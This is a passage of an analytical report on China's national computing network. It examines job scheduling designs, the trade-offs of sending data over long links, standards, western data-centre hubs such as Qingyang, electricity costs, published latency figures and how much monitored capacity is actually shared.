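A centralised scheduler assigns every job using reports from all the centres, which must cover the chips free at each centre, the software they run, the length of the queue and the bandwidth of the links. This lets it avoid giving a small job to the only centre that could take a large one. However, every assignment then depends on one system, whose reports may be out of date, and the centres' owners must let somebody else direct their machines.

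Some workshop participants wanted users to experience the whole network as one "big queue". Anyone could submit a job from anywhere, and the network would assign machines when the job was ready to run. Cloud customers often reserve machines and then leave them idle, and a shared queue would reduce that waste.

In a distributed system, centres or network routers exchange information about their load, and the router that receives a request sends it to a suitable centre. Each router needs only a short summary of the load at the possible destinations, plus the usual network information. China Mobile has pursued this idea and started a working group on it at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Zhang, Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Evolution and innovative paradigms of computing–aware networks architecture*, also argue that routers should take account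 of the load on computers, because choosing a path by the state of the links alone no longer suits the variety of services.

The weakness of a distributed system is that separate decisions can conflict. Suppose a centre announces that it has 100 free chips, and two routers each send it a 64-chip job before it updates that figure. One job will have to wait, even if another centre is idle.

Xie was sceptical about putting computing into the internet's routing. Computing jobs make up a very small share of internet traffic, Xie argued, so scheduling is better added as software on top of the existing network. This view is more convincing for C2NET. Fast decisions inside routers could help a driverless car or an online game, but a training job can easily wait while a server compares the centres.

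A hybrid system has an upper scheduler that picks a region or centre and a local one that picks the machines. The upper scheduler needs only summaries, such as the number of free chips of each type, the expected wait and the bandwidth of the link, while the local scheduler tracks individual machines. This keeps the centres' reports small and leaves owners in control, but summaries can mislead. For example, a centre may have 64 free chips scattered around the building when the job needs 64 close together on the same fast network.

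China seems to be heading for a hybrid of central and local control, largely because so many bodies own the centres. The industry ministry's node plan has one national node with regional and industry nodes beneath it. Hong and colleagues put master servers in charge in their design, but wanted providers to keep control of their own resources.

Fang Lei, the chairman of DataCanvas, would let customers decide where their jobs run. He told Wang and Yang that a company developing a large model could buy computing from both DataCanvas and a competitor, then build its own system to divide the work, because customers care most about cost. This is realistic for a company with a good engineering team, but a small business would need a broker to divide the work. "Sky computing" is a proposal to put such a broker between customers and competing clouds.

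### When a distant centre is faster

A simple sum shows whether it is worth sending a job away:

total time = queue + data size ÷ bandwidth + computing time

Suppose a job needs 100 terabytes of data and 40 hours of computing. The local centre has the data but also a 30-hour queue. A distant centre with the same chips is free now. Sending the data there (800 trillion bits) takes about 22 hours over a link of 10 billion bits a second (10 Gbit/s), or 2.2 hours at 100 Gbit/s.

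| Where the job runs | Queue | Data transfer | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local centre | 30 hours | None | 40 hours | 70 hours |
| Distant centre, 10 Gbit/s | None | 22.2 hours | 40 hours | 62.2 hours |
| Distant centre, 100 Gbit/s | None | 2.2 hours | 40 hours | 42.2 hours |

The distant centre finishes first in both cases, but at 10 Gbit/s it does so by only about eight hours. The transfer has to average at least 7.4 Gbit/s to take less time than the local queue, so the advantage disappears if the link delivers less than about three-quarters of its rated speed. Slower chips can have the same effect. If the distant centre needs 50 hours for the computing, the total rises to 72 hours, which is longer than the job would take locally. At 100 Gbit/s, the distant centre would still finish first even with both problems.

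Long links often fall short of their rated speed. A sender using ordinary internet software waits for confirmation that data have arrived and slows down when some are lost. On a 10 Gbit/s link with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, about 25 megabytes must be awaiting confirmation at any moment to keep the link full. China Mobile has developed a new transfer protocol for this problem, and the industry ministry's interconnection plan (*算力互联互通行动计划*) calls for wider use of such protocols.

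Data can travel while a job is queuing, so a scheduler that adds the two delays can make the wrong choice. If the distant centre has a ten-hour queue of its own and the transfer takes 22 hours, the job can start there after 22 hours, sooner than it could locally. Adding the delays would give 32 hours, and the scheduler would wrongly choose the local centre.

Reserving 64 chips during the 22-hour transfer would waste about 1,400 chip-hours. If the centre doesn't reserve them, another job may be using them when the data arrive. It makes sense to send the data before claiming the chips, but the scheduler then needs a good forecast of when they will be free.

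For many jobs, the transfer time hardly matters. OpenI's image-recognition walkthrough uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that takes up about 150 gigabytes and would cross a 10 Gbit/s link in two minutes. A user who runs many experiments on the same large dataset needs to send it only once if the centre keeps a copy and the scheduler sends later jobs there.

The price of a fast connection used to be another obstacle. According to Fang, annual rent could once exceed a million yuan but has fallen to between 200,000 and 300,000. Fang thinks this has turned scheduling between regions from a technical concept into a workable business. That may be true for a company that moves data every week, but an occasional user needs a shared link that someone else has paid for.

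### Running the job

The program must find its files wherever it runs. OpenI's *cloudbrain* guide describes how this works on the laboratory's own Cloud Brain machines. The user uploads the dataset and chooses an "image", a package that contains the software environment. The new job is listed as waiting until it starts running. The code, the data and any existing model then appear in folders with fixed names, so the program can use those names regardless of where the machine stores the files.

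OpenI also provides a small software package, also named c2net, that a program calls at the start to get its code and data ready. In *c2net 报错*, a user named daishj reported an error with the package and complained that OpenI's documentation and sample program were confusing. An experienced developer can get past a problem like this, but the process is far from effortless.

Starting the environment also takes time. Guo, Peng and colleagues note that a container, the usual form of such a package, often needs more than ten seconds to start a program that runs for a few milliseconds. This delay is negligible for a two-day training job but serious for a service that answers brief requests, so the operator has to keep copies running at several sites before requests arrive.

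Much of the automation is still a target. In its list of technologies, the industry ministry calls for software that can build an application and distribute it to different centres without human involvement. The software should handle at least five kinds of application by 2026, including AI programs, and pass trials in three industries. Hong and colleagues' design includes moving a running service to another centre after a failure, but OpenI's guides describe no similar feature.

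### Metering and payment

OpenI charges users in points, and they discuss its prices by the card-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. One user complained that GPUs used up points too quickly and suggested charging three points an hour for Nvidia's V100 and five for the faster A100. Another user, a beginner, had run short of points and couldn't work out how to earn more.

A price per card-hour is simple to meter, but users can't tell from it which chip is cheaper for a particular job. At the prices the first user suggested, a job that takes ten hours on a V100 would cost 30 points. The A100 would be cheaper only if it finished in less than six hours. Nobody can be sure of that without running the program on both, and comparing chips from different makers is harder still.

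Tianyi Cloud also charges by use, but in money. The customer confirms the price of the hardware, pays and waits for the job to start. Payment is straightforward when one company sells the computing and sends the bill. If one company finds the centre, another carries the data and a third owns the chips, they need a common record of what each supplied before they can divide the payment.

### Naming, measuring and comparing capacity

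A platform can't compare two centres if one reports "accelerators" and the other reports "servers", or if they measure speed at different levels of numerical precision. Queue times can be just as unclear, since "two hours" could mean yesterday's average wait or a promise about the next job. People who already know both centres can sort this out by telephone, but software choosing among a hundred centres needs them all to report the same things in the same way.

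Speed is particularly hard to standardise. Zhang, Ren and Zhang point out that general processors, GPUs and reprogrammable chips are good at different things, so no single measure rates them all fairly. Information Superbahn proposes counting "basic operations" as a common unit. This would be useful for adding up capacity, but a user would still need to know how long a particular program takes on a particular machine.

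The same researchers suggested two measures of a whole network's performance. "Goodput" is the number of jobs the network completes to the required standard in a given time, and yield is the share of submitted jobs that meet that standard. If users submit 1,000 jobs over ten hours and the network completes 900 of them properly, its goodput is 90 jobs an hour and its yield is 90 per cent. These measures are more informative than a total in PFLOPS because a network full of idle or unreliable machines would score badly on them.

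China's main standards for the national integrated computing network come from Technical Committee 609, the national committee for data standards. It released seven drafts for comment in June 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Data Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on seven technical documents*, 2025). By June 2026 it had issued nine technical documents. Zhang Xianghong of the committee told People's Daily that these had largely established the framework.

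The committee is also preparing formal national standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists 12 on which work began in January 2026 in *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026). Seven of them match the subjects of the 2025 drafts, as listed in Digital Policy Alert's entry on the end of the consultation.

| Subject of the national standard | In the 2025 drafts? | Where it matters for a job |
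|---|---|---|
| Connecting centres to the network | Yes | Joining the register |
| Interface for monitoring | Yes | Reporting free chips and queues |
| Evaluating centres | Yes | Comparing possible sites |
| Measuring computing power and efficiency | Yes | Comparing different machines |
| Managing and scheduling resources | Yes | Choosing a site |
| Operating services and matching buyers with sellers | Yes | Agreeing a deal |
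| Metering and billing | Yes | Payment |
| Pooling chips within AI centres | No | Assigning machines inside a centre |
| Guidelines for monitoring and scheduling platforms | No | Building the scheduler |
| Capacity of public transmission channels | No | Moving the data |
| Security | No | Protecting programs and data |
| Share of green electricity | No | Choosing a site by its power supply |

The nine documents probably consist of the seven drafts and two from the bottom five rows. Together the subjects cover almost every step in handling a job. However, agreeing on documents is still some way from having working software. In April 2026, more than 60 experts and industry representatives met in Beijing to review the drafts on pooling and on network connections, and suggested revisions.

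The letter Z in the project numbers marks these standards as guidance documents, the weakest class of Chinese national standard, which companies are free to ignore. SESEC's warning that European companies will have to comply with them to enter the Chinese market therefore seems premature. The standards could become compulsory in practice if the operators of the national platform refuse to connect centres that don't follow them.

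The industry ministry's own programme aims to have a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules for interconnection by the end of 2026. International agreement is further off. In June 2026 China Telecom was still proposing basic functions and requirements for a draft standard at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, in *Functional requirements of computing power modelling in computing power network* (2026).

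## How does the network depend on Eastern Data, Western Computing?

On the national integrated computing network, a scheduler can choose a different site for every job, but only from existing data centres. Eastern Data, Western Computing influences where companies build those centres, which then stay in place for decades.

Western centres need customers from other parts of the country. Xinhua's *算力网建设为中国西部撑起数字未来* (2026) reports that Guizhou, a south-western province, has 179 EFLOPS of capacity and that more than nine-tenths of its computing users are outside the province. Without them, most of Guizhou's machines would stand idle. The network, in turn, depends on places where computing is cheaper or more plentiful than near the customer. If every centre charged the same price and had the same busy hours, sending a job a thousand kilometres would bring little benefit.

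The network and Eastern Data, Western Computing depend on each other less than official accounts suggest. A company that trains large models can lease a western site for several years and rent its own line without a national scheduler. Scheduling matters more to a small firm that needs a few hundred chips for a fortnight, and to a centre's owner who wants to fill the gaps between big contracts.

### Eight hubs, and how much of the capacity is in the west

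The programme's eight hubs contain ten clusters of data centres. The descriptions below come mainly from a survey of the hubs by 央视新闻, the news service of state television.

| Hub | Clusters | Region | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | East | Computing close to Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu, and a demonstration zone near Shanghai | East and centre | Several kinds of computing for the delta's industry |
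| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | East | Processing of data from Hong Kong and Macao |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu and Chongqing | West | Computing for the big cities of the south-west |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | West | Wind and solar power |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | West | Hydropower and a mild climate |
| Gansu | Qingyang | West | Training of large models, mainly on Chinese chips |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | West | Solar power and cool, dry air |

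The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, calls for the hubs in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia to make better use of their centres and work with the east. The other four hubs are to build the capacity their own regions need. Officials call the whole layout "8+10+3", where the 3 stands for the three areas for coordinating computing with electricity.

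By the end of March 2026 the eight hubs had more than 80 per cent of China's AI computing capacity, according to People's Daily. This is good evidence that construction has become concentrated where the planners chose, but not that computing has moved west, because three of the hubs serve the richest parts of the east.

At the end of June the east had 55.9 per cent of national AI capacity, the west 32.6 per cent, central China 10.6 per cent and the north-east 0.9 per cent, according to industry ministry figures reported in IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Those shares amount to about 1,220 EFLOPS in the east and 710 in the west.

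Even if every AI chip in western China were inside a hub, the hubs outside the west would still need more than 47 per cent of the national total to bring the hubs' combined share above 80 per cent. Well over half of the hubs' capacity must therefore be outside the west. The two sets of figures are three months apart, but the margin is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

Individual cities show the same pattern. Langfang, next to Beijing, has more capacity than the whole of Guizhou. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia and one of the best-known western centres, had just over 125 EFLOPS in June 2026 (廉, 2026).

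DoNews' *我国智算总规模达245万PFLOPS，超八成集中于国家枢纽* (2026), a machine-written summary of an official's speech, gives a higher share of more than 85 per cent at the end of July. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier one because it combines the hubs with the three computing-and-electricity areas, so the hubs' own share may not have risen.

### Qingyang, from cornfields to 330 EFLOPS

The strongest evidence of a move west comes from Qingyang, a city in Gansu. When the government approved the Gansu hub in December 2021, Qingyang had no large server halls, and farmers were growing maize where its data-centre park now stands. Gansu Daily's *从“新赛道”跃向“主赛道”* (2026) puts the Qingyang cluster's computing capacity at 5,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2023, 51,000 a year later and 114,000 at the end of 2025. By early December 2026, capacity had passed 330,000 PFLOPS, nearly all of it for AI.

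The plan for 2026 was much more modest. In June, People's Daily reported that Qingyang would build 22 new data-centre buildings and expected to pass 200,000 PFLOPS by the end of the year. By August the target was 300,000 (安, 2026, *庆阳数据中心集群算力规模突破18万P*). The cluster reached that target in October, two months early, and officials now expect more than 400,000.

The new target looks difficult because Qingyang would have to add nearly 70,000 PFLOPS in less than four weeks, almost three times what it added in the previous seven weeks. It is still possible, because capacity arrives in large batches when a hall opens, and the cluster added about 90,000 PFLOPS between late August and 20 October. The plan's figure of 22 buildings probably refers to buildings started rather than finished. Builders began 14 in the first half of the year, but the cluster had only 11 completed buildings in December.

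Qingyang's computing capacity is also growing faster than the country's. At the end of 2025 the city had about 7 per cent of the national total of 1.59 million PFLOPS given in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). 颉 (2026), in *甘肃庆阳算力规模突破30万P*, reported 306,000 PFLOPS on 20 October. That is nearly 12 per cent of the national total that 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) gives for the end of September. Qingyang therefore accounted for almost a fifth of the AI capacity that China added in the first nine months or so of 2026. Other western clusters may be growing more slowly, so Qingyang's growth can't be assumed to represent the whole region's.

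Fast construction explains part of this. Builders assemble the halls from prefabricated modules in about five months, roughly a year faster than by conventional methods. One company agreed on a plot of land in 18 days and had its land certificate a week later. The province and city also offer computing vouchers and have helped set up a fund of five billion yuan for digital businesses.

Qingyang has also worked hard to find customers. It has signed computing partnerships with 78 other cities, up from 53 in July. Gansu Daily reported in July that the developers of MiniMax, Kimi, Zhipu and DeepSeek, four of China's main AI model families, had placed training work there. Local officials credit cheap electricity and their own recruiting. If they are right, Qingyang won its biggest customers through direct deals, and national scheduling has so far made little difference.

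### Electricity

Electricity for Qingyang's data centres costs 0.398 yuan per kilowatt-hour, 30 to 50 per cent less than in the main eastern computing hubs, according to *5个月建成一栋机楼 走进庆阳数据中心看算力网建设的奥妙* (李, 2026). The average temperature is about 9°C, so cooling also costs about 30 per cent less.

These figures imply an eastern price of between 0.57 and 0.80 yuan. A customer whose machines draw a steady megawatt would save between 1.5 and 3.5 million yuan a year if the centre passed on the whole difference. That would easily cover the 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year that Fang Lei quoted to 中国证券报 (2026) for a fast connection. A customer drawing 50 kilowatts would save less than the connection costs.

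But electricity is a small part of the price of AI computing. Fang's company, DataCanvas, charges 18 yuan for an hour of computing at an A100's speed. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, or perhaps 800 with its share of the server and the cooling. An hour's electricity would then cost about 0.32 yuan in Qingyang and between 0.45 and 0.64 yuan in the east, a difference of less than two per cent of the price. A large customer probably pays far less per hour, so electricity would be a larger share of its bill, but the chips would still cost much more.

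The amount of power available is a better reason to build in the west than its price. A very large cluster needs hundreds of megawatts at one site, and CCTV News (央视新闻) says the basic problem is a shortage of power in the places that want computing. For years, Qingyang's wind and solar plants could generate more power than local customers could use. In September the city signed an agreement with the data-centre company VNET for a site on the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

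China has usually sent electricity from the west to the east. Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND Corporation working paper, describe how state companies built long-distance lines from western power plants. One line, finished in under three years, runs about 2,070 kilometres from dams in Sichuan to Jiangsu. But new wind and solar plants have been built faster than new lines, and some of their output has been wasted. A data centre beside the plants can use that power on the spot and needs only a fibre cable to reach its customers.

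Kalra and colleagues explain that the central government created a market for western electricity by making eastern provinces take it. The computing programme is weaker because no scheduler has a similar power, so western centres have to win their customers.

Ningxia's main cluster, Zhongwei, has the clearest example of a data centre with its own power supply. On 2 May 2026 the state power company Datang brought a 500-megawatt solar plant there into full operation. Four dedicated lines carry its electricity to a computing park, bypassing the main grid. The company expects the plant to generate 970 million kilowatt-hours a year.

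Averaged over the 8,760 hours of the year, that is 111 megawatts, or 22 per cent of the plant's rated power. It could run about 75,000 Nvidia H100s, allowing 1.5 kilowatts for each chip with its server and cooling. But the chips need power all the time, while the panels may produce over 400 megawatts at midday and nothing at night. Jin Liang, a senior engineer on the project, told People's Daily that wind power takes over when the panels are off. On calm nights, the chips would still need stored power or power from the grid.

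A project in Qingyang pools the output of many nearby wind and solar plants. Its first phase, with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts, began supplying power in January, and a second of the same size is under construction. Together they should deliver about four billion kilowatt-hours a year. Gansu Daily reports that the project saved the park 23 million yuan in the first three quarters of 2026. At Qingyang's prices, that would buy enough electricity to run a 100-megawatt data centre for only 24 days. The park's low prices must therefore come mostly from something else, such as Gansu's generally cheap power.

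Scheduling could help with an uneven power supply by moving work to different times as well as different places. At a data-centre park in Huailai, near Beijing, the operator runs more jobs when wind and solar power are plentiful and uses batteries when their output changes, according to 人民日报. This works well if the centre has spare chips. Stopping a busy chip just to reduce power use makes little sense, since at Fang's prices the owner would lose 18 yuan of sales to save 0.32 yuan on electricity.

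These projects are still small compared with demand. Chinese data centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6 per cent of the country's electricity, and Zhongwei's new plant will produce about 0.6 per cent of that 170 billion. Electricity use in the eight hubs has grown by an average of 39.5 per cent a year over the past three years. Tian Lei of the NDRC's Energy Research Institute pointed out in Economic Daily's *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026) that power projects and data centres take different lengths of time to build. The grid company wastes money if it builds early for data centres that fill slowly, but if it builds later, finished data centres may have to wait for power.

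### Which work can go west

Rendering is the easiest work to move, and centres in Guizhou have rendered effects for more than 160 films, including *Ne Zha 2* and *The Wandering Earth 2*. Overnight data analysis, scientific simulations and backups are also easy to move because they don't need an immediate response.

Training can also go west if the whole job runs at one site. 央视新闻 reports that Chongqing sends data 2,000 kilometres to Xinjiang, where wind and solar supply the electricity for training models. Chongqing is in one of the eight official hubs but Xinjiang is not, so these jobs go where the electricity is rather than to a designated hub.

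The size of the cluster needed is a further reason to train large models in the west. According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), developing a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of 10,000 or more advanced chips, while a centre of around 100 PFLOPS can adapt smaller models or run finished ones. Land and power for the large cluster are easier to find in Gansu than in Shanghai, and many cities can house the smaller centre.

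Eastern provinces don't intend to give up training, however. In its plan for 2026–2030, Zhejiang promises to guide "warm and cold" work west, meaning work on data that people need less often or less urgently. The plan also calls for clusters in Zhejiang suited to training Chinese models, as 经济参考报's *差异化布局 AI发展“一盘棋”初具雏形* (2026) reported.

Interactive work is harder to classify. The industry ministry's 2023 plan calls for computing close to the user for factory control, financial trading, power grids and online games. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers a metre in 50 milliseconds, so it can't safely rely on a distant centre to detect obstacles. A chatbot, by contrast, may take several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, and few people would notice another 30.

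Inference for chatbots can therefore run in the west too, and some of it does. 颉 reports that Qingyang's machines process 12 trillion tokens a day, nearly 10 per cent of the national total. That is broadly consistent with Economic Daily's national figure of 140 trillion a day for March. 央视新闻 gives a much higher share, more than a quarter, for what it calls independent large models.

Qingyang's token figures support the claim that inference takes place there, but they don't reliably show how much. In August Gansu Daily gave the same 12 trillion for 2025 and 1.2 trillion for 2023. Economic Daily puts the national total at only 100 billion a day in early 2024. Qingyang, which had 5,000 PFLOPS in 2023, can't have processed twelve times the national total that year, so the newspapers must be counting different things or one of them is wrong.

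### Why the published delays disagree

Officials and companies give very different figures for the delay between east and west. The table compares them with the time light would take through a straight fibre, at 5 microseconds per kilometre. Distances are approximate.

| Published delay | Route | Distance used | Minimum one way | Minimum round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | Zhangjiakou to Beijing | 160 km | 0.8 ms | 1.6 ms |
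| 8 ms | Qingyang to the Beijing region | 900 km, to Beijing | 4.5 ms | 9 ms |
| 10 ms | Wuhan to the eight hubs | 1,100 km, to Horinger | 5.5 ms | 11 ms |
| 14 ms | Qingyang to the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area | 1,600 km, to Shenzhen | 8 ms | 16 ms |
| Under 20 ms | Every province to the eight hubs | 3,150 km, Urumqi to Shaoguan | 16 ms | 32 ms |
| Over 50 ms | Beijing or Shenzhen to western centres | 1,900 km, Shenzhen to Zhongwei | 9.5 ms | 19 ms |

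Qingyang's figures of 8 and 14 milliseconds, like Wuhan's 10, must be one-way delays. All three are about 1.8 times the one-way minimum, which is plausible for cables that bend around mountains and pass through equipment. Wuhan's figure is low mainly because the city is in the middle of the country, with no hub much more than 1,100 kilometres away.

人民日报's figure of under 20 milliseconds is the delay on links from the provinces to the hubs, although the same sentence also mentions the cables that join the hubs. The figure must be one-way. It is probably an average, or the delay from each province to a nearby hub, because a one-way trip from Urumqi in the far west to Shaoguan in the south would take about 28 milliseconds at 1.8 times the minimum delay.

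The highest figure comes from Xia Zhongmou, the chip architect at Taichu, who told 每日经济新闻 that the delay can exceed 50 milliseconds when users in Beijing or Shenzhen use computing centres in western China. Xia was describing the worst case and was probably counting the round trip, since a user waits for the answer to come back. At 1.8 times the minimum, a round trip between Shenzhen and Zhongwei takes about 34 milliseconds, and congestion or an indirect route could add the rest. A round trip between Shenzhen and Urumqi would take about 60 milliseconds even without either.

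The industry ministry's 2023 plan set a more useful target, because it accounts for distance. By 2025, the delay on direct links between hub clusters was to be no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. Cutting the delay from 1.8 to 1.5 times the minimum would save less than three milliseconds each way between Qingyang and Shenzhen. China Telecom is now laying cable beside high-speed railways, which often take the shortest route between cities, and its newest cables can carry 16 times as much data as the previous generation. The extra capacity will matter far more than the shorter delay to a company sending a large training dataset west.

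## How much computing power is connected, and how much is shared in practice?

Chinese officials publish running totals for the country's AI computing capacity and for the part that the test platform in Shenzhen monitors. In the spring of 2026 the platform monitored nearly three-quarters of the capacity. By the end of August its share had probably fallen below 60 per cent, even though it was monitoring more chips.

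### The monitored share is shrinking

The industry ministry put national computing capacity at 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March. In June, People's Daily reported that the platform monitored 1,370 EFLOPS, which it called about 72 per cent of the total (the two figures give 73 per cent). On 28 August, the National Data Administration put the monitored figure at 1,450 EFLOPS, according to Yicai (第一财经).

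The ministry's total had grown much faster. Its chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, told 央视新闻 that capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, up 177 per cent from a year earlier. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September. The ministry was still using that figure in late November (第一财经, *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026).

The two series have different dates, so the share depends on which figures one pairs.

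| Monitored capacity | National total | Monitored share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,370 EFLOPS, reported in June | 1,882 EFLOPS, end of March | 73% |
| 1,450 EFLOPS, 28 August | 2,185 EFLOPS, end of June | 66% |
| 1,450 EFLOPS, 28 August | About 2,450 EFLOPS, estimate for the same day | 59% |
| 1,450 EFLOPS, 28 August | 2,592 EFLOPS, end of September | 56% |

The estimate assumes steady growth between June and September. It is the fairest comparison in the table, because the 66 per cent overstates the platform's share by comparing its August capacity with national capacity in June. The 73 per cent may be too high for the same reason. People's Daily gave 1,370 EFLOPS as the current figure in June, when national capacity was probably a little over 2,100, which would make the true share about 65 per cent.

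Monitoring is falling behind construction, whichever month the first monitored figure dates from. The platform added 80 EFLOPS between the two reports, while China added about 560 if that figure dates from March, or about 330 if it dates from June. To keep its 73 per cent share until the end of September, the platform would have had to monitor 1,887 EFLOPS, slightly more than all the AI capacity China had in March.

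The platform covers the ten data-centre clusters and some areas outside the hubs, according to People's Daily. The hubs, which the state programme was designed around, held more than 80 per cent of national capacity in March, so at least 130 EFLOPS inside them was unmonitored. This may be because each hub is a whole region and its clusters are only part of it.

The industry ministry's own platform has connected every province, but it may not cover every chip, because a province can link its platform to the national one before all of its centres report to the province. Neither 央视新闻 nor 林 gives the share of capacity that the ministry's system covers.

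### From a monitored chip to a shared one

A monitored chip is shared only if its owner offers it to outsiders, it is free when somebody wants it, it can run the customer's program, and the two sides agree on terms. Each condition excludes some of the 1,450 EFLOPS being monitored. Officials have published that total much more prominently than any figure for how much capacity meets these conditions.

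The closest available figure for schedulable capacity comes from a single site. Liu Wu, who runs a data centre at Jianyang, near Chengdu, told Xinhuanet that it had put about 10,000 PFLOPS (10 EFLOPS) on a scheduling platform, or 0.7 per cent of what the national platform monitors. Liu's wording seems to combine the centre's own capacity with capacity it can schedule elsewhere. When a technology company submitted an urgent training job, staff found a machine for it. Outside customers do get computing this way, but staff do some of the matching.

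林 reports that the ministry's online shop has more than 10,000 registered business users and over 300 AI models, besides the suppliers and products. The monitoring system behind it has collected several billion records. These numbers measure how many organisations have signed up and how much the centres report. The user count doesn't distinguish a company that registered out of curiosity from one that trains a model every week, and 林 gives no figure for jobs run or hours sold.

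Individual customers are easier to find. Li Ran, an entrepreneur in Chengdu, told 人民日报 that using distant machines through a local platform had halved the cost of computing. 环球网 describes a small weather-forecasting company in Beijing that uses SCNet, and a laboratory in Zhengzhou that designs antibody drugs. The laboratory alternates between physical simulation and a large AI model, and access to machines suited to both cut a month-long calculation to a week.

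These cases are credible, since renting a machine for a few days costs less than buying one. But they don't show how common such use is, and any large cloud company could offer similar examples. Better evidence of a working network would be the number of jobs sent to centres that the customer's usual supplier doesn't own, the chip-hours those jobs used, and the share that finished on time.

If the centres report their workloads accurately, Peng Cheng Laboratory may already be able to calculate what percentage of China's AI chip capacity is in use on an average day. That percentage would be better evidence of whether a network is needed than another increase in the number of EFLOPS monitored.

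### Empty racks and idle chips

At the end of June, 71.4 per cent of the rack space in China's computing facilities had equipment in it, according to 今日热点网. This figure doesn't measure how much the chips are used, because a full rack may contain chips that nobody is using. Empty racks contain no chips, so they add nothing to the capacity totals and schedulers can't send work to them.

The two kinds of waste, empty racks and idle chips, multiply. If a hall has space for 1,000 racks, 714 are full, and their chips are busy half the time, the hall does the work of 357 fully used racks, or 36 per cent of its planned capacity. A computing network can help with the idle chips but not with the empty racks, which result from the decision to build the hall.

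"Utilisation" can be measured in different ways. Suppose a company rents 64 chips for a day, runs its program for 12 hours, and gets 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed while it runs. The chips' owner can report 100 per cent utilisation because a customer has paid for every chip, but the chips were busy for 50 per cent of the day and did 20 per cent of the arithmetic they could have done. Scheduling mainly raises the second figure, by giving the chips work for the other 12 hours, while better software raises the third.

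The boldest claim about the network's results comes from Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at the Henan subsidiary of Sugon, which built the machine at SCNet's core node in Zhengzhou. Cao told 新华网 that moving work between centres, and from busy hours to quiet ones, had raised utilisation across the whole network from under 50 per cent to full load.

If "the whole network" means SCNet's 250,000 GPU cards, the improvement is equivalent to adding at least 125,000 cards, more than the Zhengzhou cluster contains. The same improvement across all the capacity under national monitoring would add the equivalent of 725 EFLOPS, nearly as much as China had in total in mid-2025.

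There is good reason to doubt this claim, since Cao works for the hardware supplier and the report gives no dates or definition of utilisation. Literal full load is also implausible for a shared system, because chips sit idle while the next job loads or when too few are free for it to start. The claim makes more sense if it means that customers had reserved every card at some point. Better scheduling may well have raised utilisation, but so would rising demand for AI, and the claim doesn't separate the two.

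### Shortage and surplus at the same time

Many Chinese companies can't get enough computing power. Tang Daosheng of Tencent told 中国证券报 in June that the company had always been rather short of it and that supply was holding back the use of its models. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 per cent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, less than it had planned. Its president, Liu Chiping, said this was because for long periods the company couldn't buy the GPUs it wanted. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent 31.9 billion yuan, or about 128 billion at an annual rate.

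Chip makers describe the same shortage. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) quotes Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president at the GPU designer Moore Threads, as saying that demand exceeds supply. Dong compared the present to a railway boom, when cement is bound to run short. A chip seller would be expected to say this. Tencent's evidence is stronger because Tencent is a buyer and missing its own spending target was embarrassing.

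Yet some centres have idle machines, the chip architect Xia Zhongmou told 每日经济新闻. These machines may not suit the companies that need more computing power. Tencent wants thousands of recent chips in one place, for years. An idle centre may have a few hundred older chips, from a maker whose software Tencent doesn't use, and they may be free only at night. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) names mixed chips in different regions, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply with demand as growing constraints on the industry.

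A scheduler solves only one of these three problems, which is matching users with free chips. It can find 64 suitable chips in Gansu for a small company in Shanghai, but it can't combine eight groups of eight chips in eight cities into the tightly linked machine that a large training job needs. The national shortage of computing is therefore a weaker argument for the network than it seems, because much of the unmet demand is for large clusters of good chips, and the idle stock probably contains few of those.

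The shortage may also reduce the computing power available to share. When computing is scarce, an owner with good chips can usually rent them long-term to a nearby customer, so the chips left for a national pool will tend to be the ones that local customers didn't want.

### The critics and the official answer

Xia, who complained that the network had missed its targets, said that in the early years companies concentrated on individual data centres and the industry had not agreed on where to put them. China also lacked enough computing capacity, and enough real work to run on it, for scheduling to be useful. Without users, nobody has a reason to build a scheduler. If Xia is right, the slow start was not mainly an engineering failure, and the growth of AI since then should help.

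Two members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave the newspaper different explanations. Wu Hequan blamed poor cooperation between centres rather than a lack of cables. 人民日报 reports that 145 trunk cables had been built around the hubs by the end of 2025.

Liu Yunjie emphasised the network more, because computing has to reach its users over one. Liu said that if the centres are poorly connected, they remain isolated, and buyers and sellers can't find each other. The government wants more than 70 per cent of the population and economy to be using new AI devices and agents by 2027, and over 90 per cent by 2030. Liu thought networks, computing and applications all still needed a great deal of work.

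Wu and Liu disagree less than they seem to, because a cable can connect two cities without giving a small company in one of them an affordable fast link to a computing centre in the other. More fibre won't by itself bring idle machines into use, as Wu argues, and many users still can't reach those machines in practice, as Liu points out.

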